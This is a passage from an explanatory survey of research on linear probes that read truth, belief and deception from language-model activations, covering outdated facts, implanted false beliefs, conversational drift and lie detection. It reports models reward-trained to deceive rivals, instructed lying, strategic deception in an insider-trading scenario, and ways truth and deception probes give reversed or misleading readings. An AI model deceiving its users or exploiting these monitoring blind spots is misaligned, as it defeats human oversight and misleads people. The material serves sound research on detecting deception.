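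A direct comparison would have one model answer questions about both myths and family facts in its own words. If a probe still did better on myths the model never corrects than on false family facts, published corrections would be less likely to explain its success on TruthfulQA.

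## Can a probe tell that a fact has gone out of date?

Outdated facts are a good test of whether a probe can flag a confident false belief. Llama-2, whose training data stops in September 2022, answers "Wolf" when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. Tom Wolf was governor until January 2023, so the answer was true throughout the last years of the training data, and a model that learned that data well can still be confident and wrong. With a popular myth, the model may also have learned published corrections, but no article from before September 2022 reports that Wolf has left office. Public records also show exactly when the answer became false.

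Researchers use "drift" to mean a change in a fact after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The most detailed study of drift is *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026). They took 1,342 facts from Wikidata about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, and turned them into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They put these questions to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A program compared each answer with the dated list of who held each role and sorted it into one of five main categories. The examples in the table are from Llama-2, and the last column totals the answers from all six models.

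| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Answer | Correct answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | 2,615 |
| Former holder, unchanged fact | No | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | 1,903 |
| Holder who left before the cutoff | Yes | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | 454 |
| Holder at the cutoff | Yes | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | 396 |
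| Invented holder | Yes | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | 2,139 |

The table leaves out the largest group, 12,473 other wrong answers about facts that had not changed. These make up 59% of all answers, so the models often didn't have the facts in the first place.

Only answers like "Wolf" were true when training ended. "Tuchel" was already out of date, because Thomas Tuchel had left the football club PSG well before Llama-2's cutoff. Answers like "Wolf" make up 13% of the wrong answers about changed facts, while 72% name someone who never held the position. So the study is mostly about questions on changed facts, and much less about beliefs that were once true.

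### Predicting change is different from predicting error

The drift probe is linear and reads the activation at the start of the answer. It is trained to predict whether the correct holder in the year of the question took over after the model's cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues put all questions about the same fact into either the training set or the test set, so a probe can't do well by memorising facts.

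The first AUROCs were 0.94 to 0.98, but a probe could get many questions right just by detecting the year, because a question about 2014 can't involve a change after 2022. When the researchers trained and tested only on questions about years after the cutoff, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.93, averaging 0.87. The year may still help a little, because a fact has had more time to change by 2026 than by 2023, but removing time expressions from the prompts lowered the average AUROC for five models only from 0.92 to 0.88.

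Correctness probes, uncertainty probes and a probe trained with CCS scored only 0.53 to 0.56 at predicting drift. Token entropy and semantic entropy did no better. According to the paper's abstract, such methods are "blind to drift by construction".

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect detector of false answers would do badly on this test. It would flag wrong answers about both changed and unchanged facts, and only about 15% of the answers about unchanged facts were correct. If the proportions are similar for years after the cutoff, the detector would rank a changed fact above an unchanged one in 15% of pairs and tie in the other 85%, giving an AUROC for drift of 0.15 + 0.85/2, or about 0.58. A correctness probe that scores 0.55 may be missing outdated answers, but this test can't show that it is.

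A drift probe can't replace a hallucination probe either. Even a perfect drift detector would flag only 17% of the wrong answers in the whole dataset, because most of them are about facts that hadn't changed.

The entropy of individual answers is more informative. Among outdated answers like "Tuchel", 31% had lower entropy than the typical correct answer. The figure would be 50% if the models were equally confident in both kinds of answer. The models were therefore less confident in outdated answers overall, but they gave many of them as confidently as correct ones.

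Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe to separate answers like "Tuchel" from invented ones like "Bilić". Its AUROC averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. This fits what Cheang and colleagues found, that activations show whether a model is recalling something about the subject. The estimates are rough for some models. Qwen-2.5, for example, gave only 18 answers of the "Tuchel" kind, so its test set can have held only a handful.

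### What near-perpendicular directions show

The drift probe's weights are nearly perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes, with cosines within 0.08 of zero. Elbadry and colleagues take this as evidence that models encode drift separately from error and uncertainty.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. The correctness and uncertainty probes were also nearly perpendicular (cosine at most 0.15), even though their scores were clearly correlated. When each direction was instead computed as a difference between average activations, the cosine between drift and the other two signals ranged from 0.09 to 0.60 across the models, reaching 0.60 for drift and uncertainty in Llama-2. The researchers explain that the models also answer most changed facts incorrectly, so the averages mix several signals, while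 a trained probe picks out what is specific to its label.

A stronger test removes a direction from the activations and trains the drift probe again. For a direction u of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Removing the direction u = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves h′ = (0, 4), and no linear probe can use what was in the first entry. If the drift probe had only been detecting uncertainty, removing the uncertainty direction should make it less accurate. Removing both the correctness and the uncertainty direction changed its AUROC by at most 0.002. The team then removed ten correctness directions in turn, finding each new one by training another probe on what was left. That changed the AUROC for drift by at most 0.006, and doing the same with uncertainty changed it by at most 0.005.

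So a linear probe can predict drift without the directions that the other probes use. But this test isn't very sensitive to overlap. When the researchers applied it to correctness and uncertainty, which are known to be related, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.020. The test also doesn't measure whether a correctness probe can separate "Wolf" from correct answers, which matters for catching outdated beliefs.

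### Could the probe be forecasting?

A probe can't detect from a model's activations that a fact changed after the training cutoff, because the change isn't in the training data. If it is trained on labels that include later knowledge, it can only learn to estimate how likely that kind of fact is to have changed.

Some changes are easy to forecast. Pennsylvania doesn't allow a governor a third consecutive term, so a model trained on data up to September 2022 could have learned that Tom Wolf would leave office in January 2023. A probe might also use a much simpler cue, such as how often the position changes hands.

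Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a baseline that uses no activations. For each fact, they computed ρ, the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and then estimated the chance of a change by the year of the question:

volatility score = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

If a club has changed coach every two years, ρ is 0.5 and the score two years after the cutoff is 0.63. For a company that has changed owner once in ten years, the score after the same two years is 0.18. On questions about facts with at least one earlier change (92% of questions), this baseline scored 0.709 and the drift probe scored 0.905. The probe scored higher within each of the four kinds of fact, by 0.11 to 0.16. On the remaining 8%, the baseline can't rank the questions, and the probe scored 0.777.

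The probe therefore uses more than a count of past changes. But the baseline is a crude forecast that leaves out term limits, planned elections, how long the current holder has been in place and whether the team is losing, and a model may have learned about all of these. A better comparison would be a classifier trained on the same drift labels, using only the text of the question.

Such a classifier would probably do well. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained one to tell whether the answer to a question changes over time. It reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.91 on real users' questions in seven languages. The language models' own uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether the answer changes (0.17 to 0.35). The task in the drift study is harder because all its questions are about things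 that can change, but the text still shows whether a question is about a football coach or a company's owner.

Activations also contain information about whether a fact is of a kind that can change. In *MuLan* (2024), Fierro, Garneau and colleagues trained linear probes to separate changeable facts, such as which team someone plays for, from fixed ones, such as a place of birth. For most models, the probes were 74% to 89% accurate on kinds of fact they had not seen in training, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier that used only the words of the question templates. In *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Cheng, Li and colleagues used a similar classifier to decide when a chatbot should look something up. It identified time-sensitive questions with 87% to 88% accuracy, though the two classes of training question came from different datasets, so some of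 that accuracy may come from recognising the dataset. Neither probe needs information about whether a particular fact has changed.

A drift probe might also use a trace of when the model learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence. The facts were about famous people whose names had been replaced with random strings. A linear probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. After long further training on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%. Ordinary training also mixes old and new documents, so the order in which a model learns facts is a poor indicator of their age. It is therefore unclear whether a drift probe could make much use of this trace.

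### Comparing models with different cutoffs

A probe that only recognised changeable facts should give the same question similar scores in different models. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with facts that changed after one model's cutoff but before another's. In 985 questions, the fact changed after Llama-2's cutoff but before Qwen-2.5's, which is June 2024. Both models received identical prompts, and the Llama-2 probe gave the higher score 99.2% of the time. Across twelve pairs of models, the figure ranged from 97.5% to 99.8%.

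Each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the probe detects something about the model's own knowledge. A change of coach in 2023 counts as drift in Llama-2's labels but not in Qwen's. A text classifier trained on Llama-2's labels, without either model's activations, would tend to give such questions higher scores than one trained on Qwen's, because Llama-2's labels come from an earlier cutoff. Using identical prompts rules out the question alone as an explanation, but not the labels.

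The 985 questions also make up 28% of the dataset, although the researchers normally hold out only a fifth of the facts for testing. Unless they used cross-validation here, the probes had trained on many of these facts, with opposite labels for the two models. That would help explain why the result is so much better than the probes' usual AUROC of 0.87. Repeating the comparison with text classifiers would show how much of the result depends on the models.

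A comparison within one model is more convincing. The answers "Toshiba" and "Tuchel" both name former holders, but only the fact behind "Tuchel" changed after the cutoff. In all six models, the drift probe's average score was positive for answers like "Tuchel" and negative for answers like "Toshiba". So the probe isn't just detecting that the model named a former holder, though it could still be responding to differences between the questions.

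Probes trained on the original four kinds of fact transferred fairly well to 14 new kinds, including honours and sports. Their average AUROC was 0.785, compared with 0.807 for probes trained on every kind except the one being tested. The probe worked better on facts whose holders often appear near dates in a large public collection of web text. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

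The cutoffs are uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates where models' knowledge ends, puts Llama 3.1's cutoff at about October 2023, while the drift study uses December. It also finds that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because later stages of training used newer text. A model may therefore have learned about some changes that are labelled as unknown to it, and a probe could then be detecting knowledge instead of forecasting. Elbadry and colleagues dropped every training fact whose label would differ if the cutoff were up to a year earlier or later, and the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. However, the test labels still relied on the stated cutoff dates.

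### Choosing which answers to check

A forecast can be useful even if it doesn't reveal what a model knows. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers against Wikidata. For each method, the system checked the answers to the questions that the method ranked highest.

| Method of choosing | Outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| Drift probe | 63% |
| Volatility score | 49% |
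| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Random choice | 20% |

The correctness probe is a useful control because it has the same design as the drift probe and reads the same activations. Its poor result shows that access to activations isn't enough and that the training labels matter a great deal. The volatility score does better than the correctness probe without access to the model, but it needs a history of each fact. For facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the drift probe found 48% and entropy found 44%, so most of the drift probe's advantage over entropy disappears when the history isn't informative.

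The simulation assumes that every check returns the right answer. Its accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Checking a random 20% of the answers gives an accuracy of 71.7%, which implies that the models get about 65% right without any checks, but the counts of correct answers are far too low for that. The shares in the table are probably a better way to compare the methods.

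### When the model has also learned the newer answer

Few other studies test probes on facts that have changed. The closest, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of outdated answer, where the model's training data contains both the old fact and its replacement. For example, if a company changed its chief executive two years before the training cutoff, the model may name the old one when asked who runs the company, but the new one when the question begins "As of 2023".

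Hossain and colleagues collected 8,746 such changes from Wikidata and compared the probabilities that four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave to the old and new names. When the question had no date, the models preferred the old name about 53% of the time. The researchers then kept only the cases where a model gave the new name a reasonably high probability once the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, depending on the model, adding the date changed the model's preference from the old name to the new one.

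The models also chose the newer of two supplied names in 61% to 81% of these conflicts when the date was added in a second way, such as "In 2023:" before the question. This suggests that the preference doesn't depend on one particular wording. But when the models could write freely, they often didn't name anyone, and no method consistently got them to give the newer name.

A linear probe trained to detect when a model's answer contradicts something the model has learned scored an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66 on questions about countries, companies, clubs and other subjects that were not in the probe's training data. It scored 0.60 to 0.69 on an earlier split of the data, which let the same subject appear in both training and testing.

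The result is inconclusive. The test sets contained only 32 to 87 conflicts per model, and the researchers chose the layer for a different purpose, because copying activations there changed the most answers. The probe also read activations at the end of the question, before the model had given either name. The newer fact may have little effect on the activations until a date in the prompt triggers it, in which case the probe would have no contradiction to detect.

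## What does a probe report when a false belief has been put into the model?

When a model repeats a myth or names a former governor as the current one, researchers can only infer from its behaviour whether it believes what it writes. If they put a false claim into the model themselves, they know what they changed. They can compare the altered model with the original, and test how firmly the altered model holds the claim before applying a probe.

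Slocum and colleagues, whose cake and gravity examples appeared earlier, did this with 24 false claims, implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting** puts the claim in a system prompt, a text that the model processes before the conversation begins. Claude wrote 20 prompts for each claim, all meant to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the one that worked best.
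- **Editing** uses an algorithm that changes the weights in one layer, so that a subject such as the best temperature for baking cakes leads to a new answer.
- **Document training** continues the model's training on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A language model wrote the documents. They average about 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens about a single invented fact.

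The claims fell into four levels of plausibility.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model had already learned | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it | 5 |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the real event | 5 |
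| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it | 5 |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history | 9 |

### How firmly the models held the claims

Editing worked badly, often changing one detail or consequence of a claim without giving the model a coherent belief. Prompting and document training looked about equally good at first. With either method, models used most of the false claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them, and gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as well as English.

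Prompting and document training gave different results when the models were challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The implanted claim was that the amendment had passed, and both a prompted model and a document-trained model said so when asked. The researchers then told each model that another model with some false beliefs had written this answer, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The document-trained model objected to a minor detail and repeated that the amendment had passed.

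Document-trained models also kept asserting most of their false claims in debates and when prompted to reason from first principles, though they stopped asserting some egregious ones. Longer reasoning made little difference. A document-trained Qwen3-32B rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning, even when the prompt encouraged it to look for contradictions.

To check whether these models were only playing along, the team told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answers, but kept to them much less often than the document-trained models did when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The team also put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the content was false. This weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims.

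### Implanted claims read as true

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge unrelated to the implanted claims. The model processed a sentence about a Colombian airline, for example, followed by the right or wrong category, such as "company" or "plant". The team fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of 200 such answers, then applied it to multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim, once with the correct answer and once with the implanted one. They counted how often the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false.

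After document training, the probe classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false at a high rate for most claims, except the most egregious ones. It had been trained to recognize the activations of true answers using examples about airlines and plants, and the implanted falsehoods now produced similar activations.

This is better evidence that a truth probe tracks what a model believes than the results on popular misconceptions are. Only the model changes here, while the questions and answers stay the same, so wording or fame can't explain the swapped readings, as they might for a myth. We would also expect the swap from the clock tower argument, since none of the probe's labels carried any information about the implanted claim. A hallucination probe would probably do no better unless its labels covered similar errors.

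The result was less clear when the models' answers were ordinary sentences instead of multiple-choice letters. The probe then misclassified many claims even in the unaltered model, so it had probably not learned to handle that format.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs about right and wrong. Haralambiev argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) that when a model believes its harmful conduct is right, there is little for a deception probe to detect.

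### Prompted claims read as true as well

The standard probe also classified most false claims introduced by a prompt as true and the correct answers as false. This is harder to explain because, by the definition of belief used so far, the model doesn't believe those claims. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still has everything it learned about the Kansas vote, and it abandons the false claim when challenged.

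The probe may be tracking the answer the model is committed to in the current conversation, or the model may treat the prompt as evidence and accept the claim until given a reason to doubt it. A follow-up test by Slocum and colleagues fits both explanations. When they added a warning that the model had been trained on something false, the probe's readings fell more for claims made in the prompt than for claims the model had learned from training documents.

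On either explanation, one reading shows at most how the model is treating a claim in that context, not whether it would still accept the claim a moment later. If a chatbot answers from retrieved documents, for example, a probe could score a false statement in a document as true even though the model has learned the correct fact. Finding out what the model believes requires taking readings in several contexts, including ones that challenge the claim, and comparing them with what the model does.

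A different way of reading activations does reveal a sign of the conflict. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle-layer activation is pushing the model towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while Qwen3-8B processed text that relied on a false claim. In the unaltered model, these words came up far more with the claim in the prompt than with no claim. The same increase did not appear in a model trained on documents about the claim, although the words still came up for other false claims.

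The two experiments aren't directly comparable. Sutradhar and Roger used a much smaller model and stated each claim in a single sentence, whereas Slocum and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 20 prompts. The unaltered Qwen also wouldn't write as if the claims were simply true, so it processed text that another model had written that way. The results were similar when it processed only the prompt. Still, the two experiments suggest that a "true" reading from a standard probe doesn't rule out a trace of the correct fact elsewhere in the activations.

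The lens can also mislead by showing few signs of objection to a claim that the model holds only weakly. Sutradhar and Roger trained another version of Qwen to accept whatever claim appears inside a special tag in its prompt. The training documents covered roughly a thousand true and false claims, and each document was preceded by its claim in the tag. When the tag contained a new false claim, words like "false" came up in the lens about as rarely as they did for a model trained on documents about that one claim. But when challenged, the tag-trained model gave up its claims more easily than the models trained on documents about a single claim.

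### Searching for any difference at all

The standard probe tests whether an implanted falsehood looks more like a typical truth or a typical falsehood. An implanted falsehood could look like a truth on this test and still differ from real knowledge in some other way. Slocum and colleagues searched for such differences with what they call an adversarial probe.

The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each topic in turn. Unlike the standard probe, this one was trained with labels marking which implanted claims were false, so it could use anything those claims had in common. The true implanted claims served as a control, because a probe that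 flagged everything learned from synthetic documents would wrongly label them false.

The adversarial probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all the claims about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about events before it. When the team left the true implanted claims out of the training data, so that the probe could also use traces of synthetic documents, it detected more of the false claims about earlier events. It still often classified two of those five claims, and all the claims about later events, as true.

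The failures on later events are unsurprising because the model had learned nothing that contradicted those claims. The claims about the three earlier events are more interesting because the model's original training data did contradict them. These claims are the closest this experiment comes to an ordinary confident false belief about a recent event. Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that passed as linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. With more training topics or a larger model, a probe might find one.

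### Why a difference need not mean disbelief

Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding, when the adversarial probe succeeds, that the model still represents the implanted claim as false. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. Some of these respond to conspiracy theories and false statements about geography, which fits that conclusion. But one responds to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to crawl around the moon, and others respond to things that are normal or conventional.

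The last group probably comes from the way the documents were written. Words expressing surprise are much more common in them than in ordinary web text, so the model may have learned the implanted claims as surprising facts. A person can be surprised that a day on Venus is longer than its year and still believe it.

Training on a narrow subject also leaves traces in a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues compared activations before and after a simpler version of document training, using web text unrelated to the implanted claim. The differences still contained information about the claim, and adding more of the difference to the model's activations made it write text like the training documents. Mixing in ordinary web pages weakened the effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines these traces for several of the same claims, including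 the one about cakes, and finds that measures to reduce them also affect how strongly the model holds the claim.

A false belief that a model picks up from scattered web pages during ordinary training would not have these marks, so the adversarial probe's results may overstate how well it would find natural errors. The probe also requires false beliefs that someone has already identified, which the user of a hallucination probe doesn't have.

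### Misleading context and confidence

False information can also enter a model through ordinary use, for example in a web page it retrieves. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was. It answered "Joe Biden", which was out of date but had been true when its training ended. When the prompt stated that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the model named Oliver Trump and gave the first token of that answer a higher score than it had given "Joe".

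They then had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors, and sampled 15 answers to each question from three models. With these passages, nearly all the answers to many questions were wrong, including some questions that the models had mostly got right without a passage. Many of the wrong answers were confident. Resampling would make such an answer look like a confident false belief, even when the model answers correctly without the passage. Probes trained to predict whether an answer was reliable did better than the uncertainty measures, so the activations contained some information that confidence alone did not show.

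Context can change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured this direction as the difference between a model's activations when it was about to support a true position and when it was about to support a false one. They compared the directions with and without a relevant passage in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most alike in the middle layers, but never identical. The angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it.

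If a passage rotates the difference by 60 degrees without changing its length, a probe aligned with the original direction registers only half the separation between true and false, because cos 60° = 0.5. At 90 degrees it registers none. In practice, context also tended to make the difference longer, which would offset some of the loss. These measurements may partly reflect something other than truth, because the prompts specified which position the models should support.

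### How a conversation changes the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe's readings flipped after an "opposite day" prompt that included a few inverted answers. The team therefore added examples with that prompt to the training data, to get a probe that doesn't just follow the expected answer.

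The researchers then inserted ready-made conversations before the questions. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in another it comes to call itself a god. After each stage, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the factual one and added up the differences over all the questions to get a margin. Suppose the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is "No", as the researchers assume. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1, the margin for that question is 3. If the conversation changes the scores to −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", the margin becomes −2, which means the probe now rates the false answer as more factual.

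The margin turned negative for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general questions. Gemma hadn't written these conversations, but a live conversation with it about consciousness had a similar effect. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The model may be taking on a role that the conversation suggests. A developer who checked the probe on general facts during such a conversation would find it working normally and miss the reversal on the topic under discussion.

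More ordinary exchanges can also shift a probe's score. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then kept it fixed as the conversation went on. Its score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score predicts a correct answer. When the user asked again without giving any new evidence, the model stayed wrong on 81 questions, and the average score for those answers rose by 0.38. On questions that the probe had not been trained on, the rise was 0.32.

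The score also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. It fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not the truth. But a truth detector would also show both of these changes. Only the rise when the model persisted in an error is evidence against truth detection, and repetition may raise the score of any answer. That rise also appeared in Llama-3-8B on new questions, but did not appear reliably in four other models.

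For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC on new questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after the user argued for a wrong answer. Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 on the first answers and 0.86 after the argument.

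## What does a probe read when a model is told to give a false answer?

An instruction to lie should change a model's answer but not its belief, whereas a user's arguments, as in Tran's conversations, may change both. Researchers can therefore study known falsehoods by asking a model a set of questions, dropping the ones it gets wrong to exclude honest mistakes, and asking the rest again with an instruction to answer falsely. They then compare the activations behind the honest and dishonest answers.

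The well-known claim that a model's activations reveal its lies comes from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), but the experiment did not involve telling a model to lie. Azaria and Mitchell wrote about 6,000 sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34, and labelled each only as true or false. Their truth probes classified 71% of sentences on an unseen topic correctly with one model of about 7 billion parameters and 83% with another. Levinstein and Herrmann later rebuilt these probes.

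In a second test, one of the models, OPT-6.7b, generated 245 statements, about half of them true. The probe's AUROC on these was 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the layer. The false statements were ordinary errors rather than lies, and Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model may detect such an error only after generating it. For example, once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it is unlikely to finish the sentence correctly.

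### Four things a probe could read

Suppose a model always follows instructions and knows that a clear sky is blue. The table shows what its activations might contain just before it answers a yes-or-no question.

| Question | Instruction | Correct answer | Answer about to be given | Told to lie? | Do the two answers conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a clear sky blue? | Be honest | Yes | Yes | No | No |
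| Is a clear sky green? | Be honest | No | No | No | No |
| Is a clear sky blue? | Lie | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is a clear sky green? | Lie | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model's uncertainty about the sky's colour is low in all four rows, so an uncertainty detector should score them alike, while a contradiction detector should flag the bottom two. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes use something other than output uncertainty. In Gemma 3 models, the probes' correlation with entropy was at most 0.45, and controlling for entropy changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

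But that leaves all four columns as possible explanations. In the honest rows, the correct answer is always the answer the model is about to give, so researchers who train a probe on those rows alone can't tell which of the two it has learned to read. Adding the dishonest rows separates those two. However, the instruction to lie and the conflict between the answers are either both present or both absent in every row, so more data of this kind will never separate them. Researchers would need a model that sometimes disobeys, or a true sentence placed after an instruction to lie.

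### Why a truth probe can give reversed readings

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, designed a game to separate the correct answer from the answer the model is about to give. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and every prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a particular letter. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards, such as +1.5 for deceiving a rival and −2 for telling a rival the truth, until it answered every rival falsely.

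Jayabahu then trained a linear probe to predict the secret value from the activation just before the answer, using only conversations with allies. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a prompt with the value 1 than to a prompt with the value 0. On conversations with rivals, the AUROC averaged 0.006 at the last layer, so the probe nearly always ranked the values the wrong way round. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

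The reversal follows if the first probe reads the answer that the game calls for. With a rival, that answer is 0 when the value is 1, and 1 when the value is 0. A probe that ranks the answers correctly must therefore rank the values in reverse:

AUROC for the value = 1 − AUROC for the required answer

The same probe scores 0.006 for the secret value and 0.994 for the required answer. It was trained only on conversations where the two were equal, so its training favoured neither.

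Probes trained on honest conversations don't always reverse, though. Two other models failed to learn the game properly and gave every rival the same answer, whatever the secret value was. In those models, the probes trained on allies scored 0.82 and 0.97 for the secret value. A probe that read the required answer would have scored close to 0, and one that read the model's actual answer would have scored about 0.5, because that answer never changed. These probes were evidently reading mostly the secret value.

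A probe's reading also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the probes trained on allies read the value correctly through layer 16 of 42 and reversed only in later layers. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) found a similar pattern in a 70-billion-parameter model told to answer true-or-false questions honestly or dishonestly. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained under one instruction were about 90% accurate under the other. After layer 23, the probes for the two instructions pointed in opposite directions. Both results make sense if the middle layers represent the correct answer and the later layers prepare the answer the model will give.

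Testing a probe on more honest data doesn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one wording of its instructions. The first probe had been trained under that wording and the second under a different one. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

Training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled examples of a model lying, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model doing so. In this experiment it also gave the probe about twice as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement. And because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may have been detecting a copy of that value carried over from the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the value by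 comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe could read a stated value by layer 4, but for the inferred value it was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. That counts against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in this version of the game.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the better probe reads. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along that probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

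Ying and colleagues separated truth from the expected answer in ordinary factual statements. They told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed this with true or false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because they went against the prompt. With these labels, a probe that tracked truth would score near 0, and one that tracked whether the statement followed the prompt would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they did neither consistently. The probe trained on every kind of example did well here too, so it can't have been tracking truth alone.

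### Telling two instructions apart

A probe can be trained to detect the instruction a model was given rather than the truth of its reply. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B to be honest or deceptive, inserted a random true fact as its reply, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two cases. They then tested the probe on responses the model wrote itself, in scenarios such as insider trading. According to a summary in *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), the probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate.

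These scores are far higher than the roughly 0.7 that probes reach on a model's own confident errors. But the probe was trained only on true replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that it partly detects whether a scenario involves deception, not only whether the response is deceptive. An honest reply in a conversation about fraud could therefore raise the score.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a similar design with Gemma 2 9B. The same factual statements, some true and some false, appear after both instructions, so the label doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. The paper concludes that such probes detect the intent to deceive, not the content of a reply. But it also reports that the choice of instructions explains 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC. If the probes detected only intent, the exact wording of the instructions should matter much less.

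Jayabahu worked out how often a label for the instruction agrees with a label for actual lying. Take questions on which one instruction asks for the truth and the other for a lie, and use each instruction equally often:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − share of lies when told to be honest) + share of lies when told to lie]

Llama-3.1-8B lied in 12% of cases when told to be honest and 69% when told to lie, so its behaviour matched the instruction in ½ × (0.88 + 0.69), or about 78%, of cases. A detector that only recognised the instruction would therefore appear 78% accurate at detecting lies. If the model always obeyed, the same detector would appear 100% accurate.

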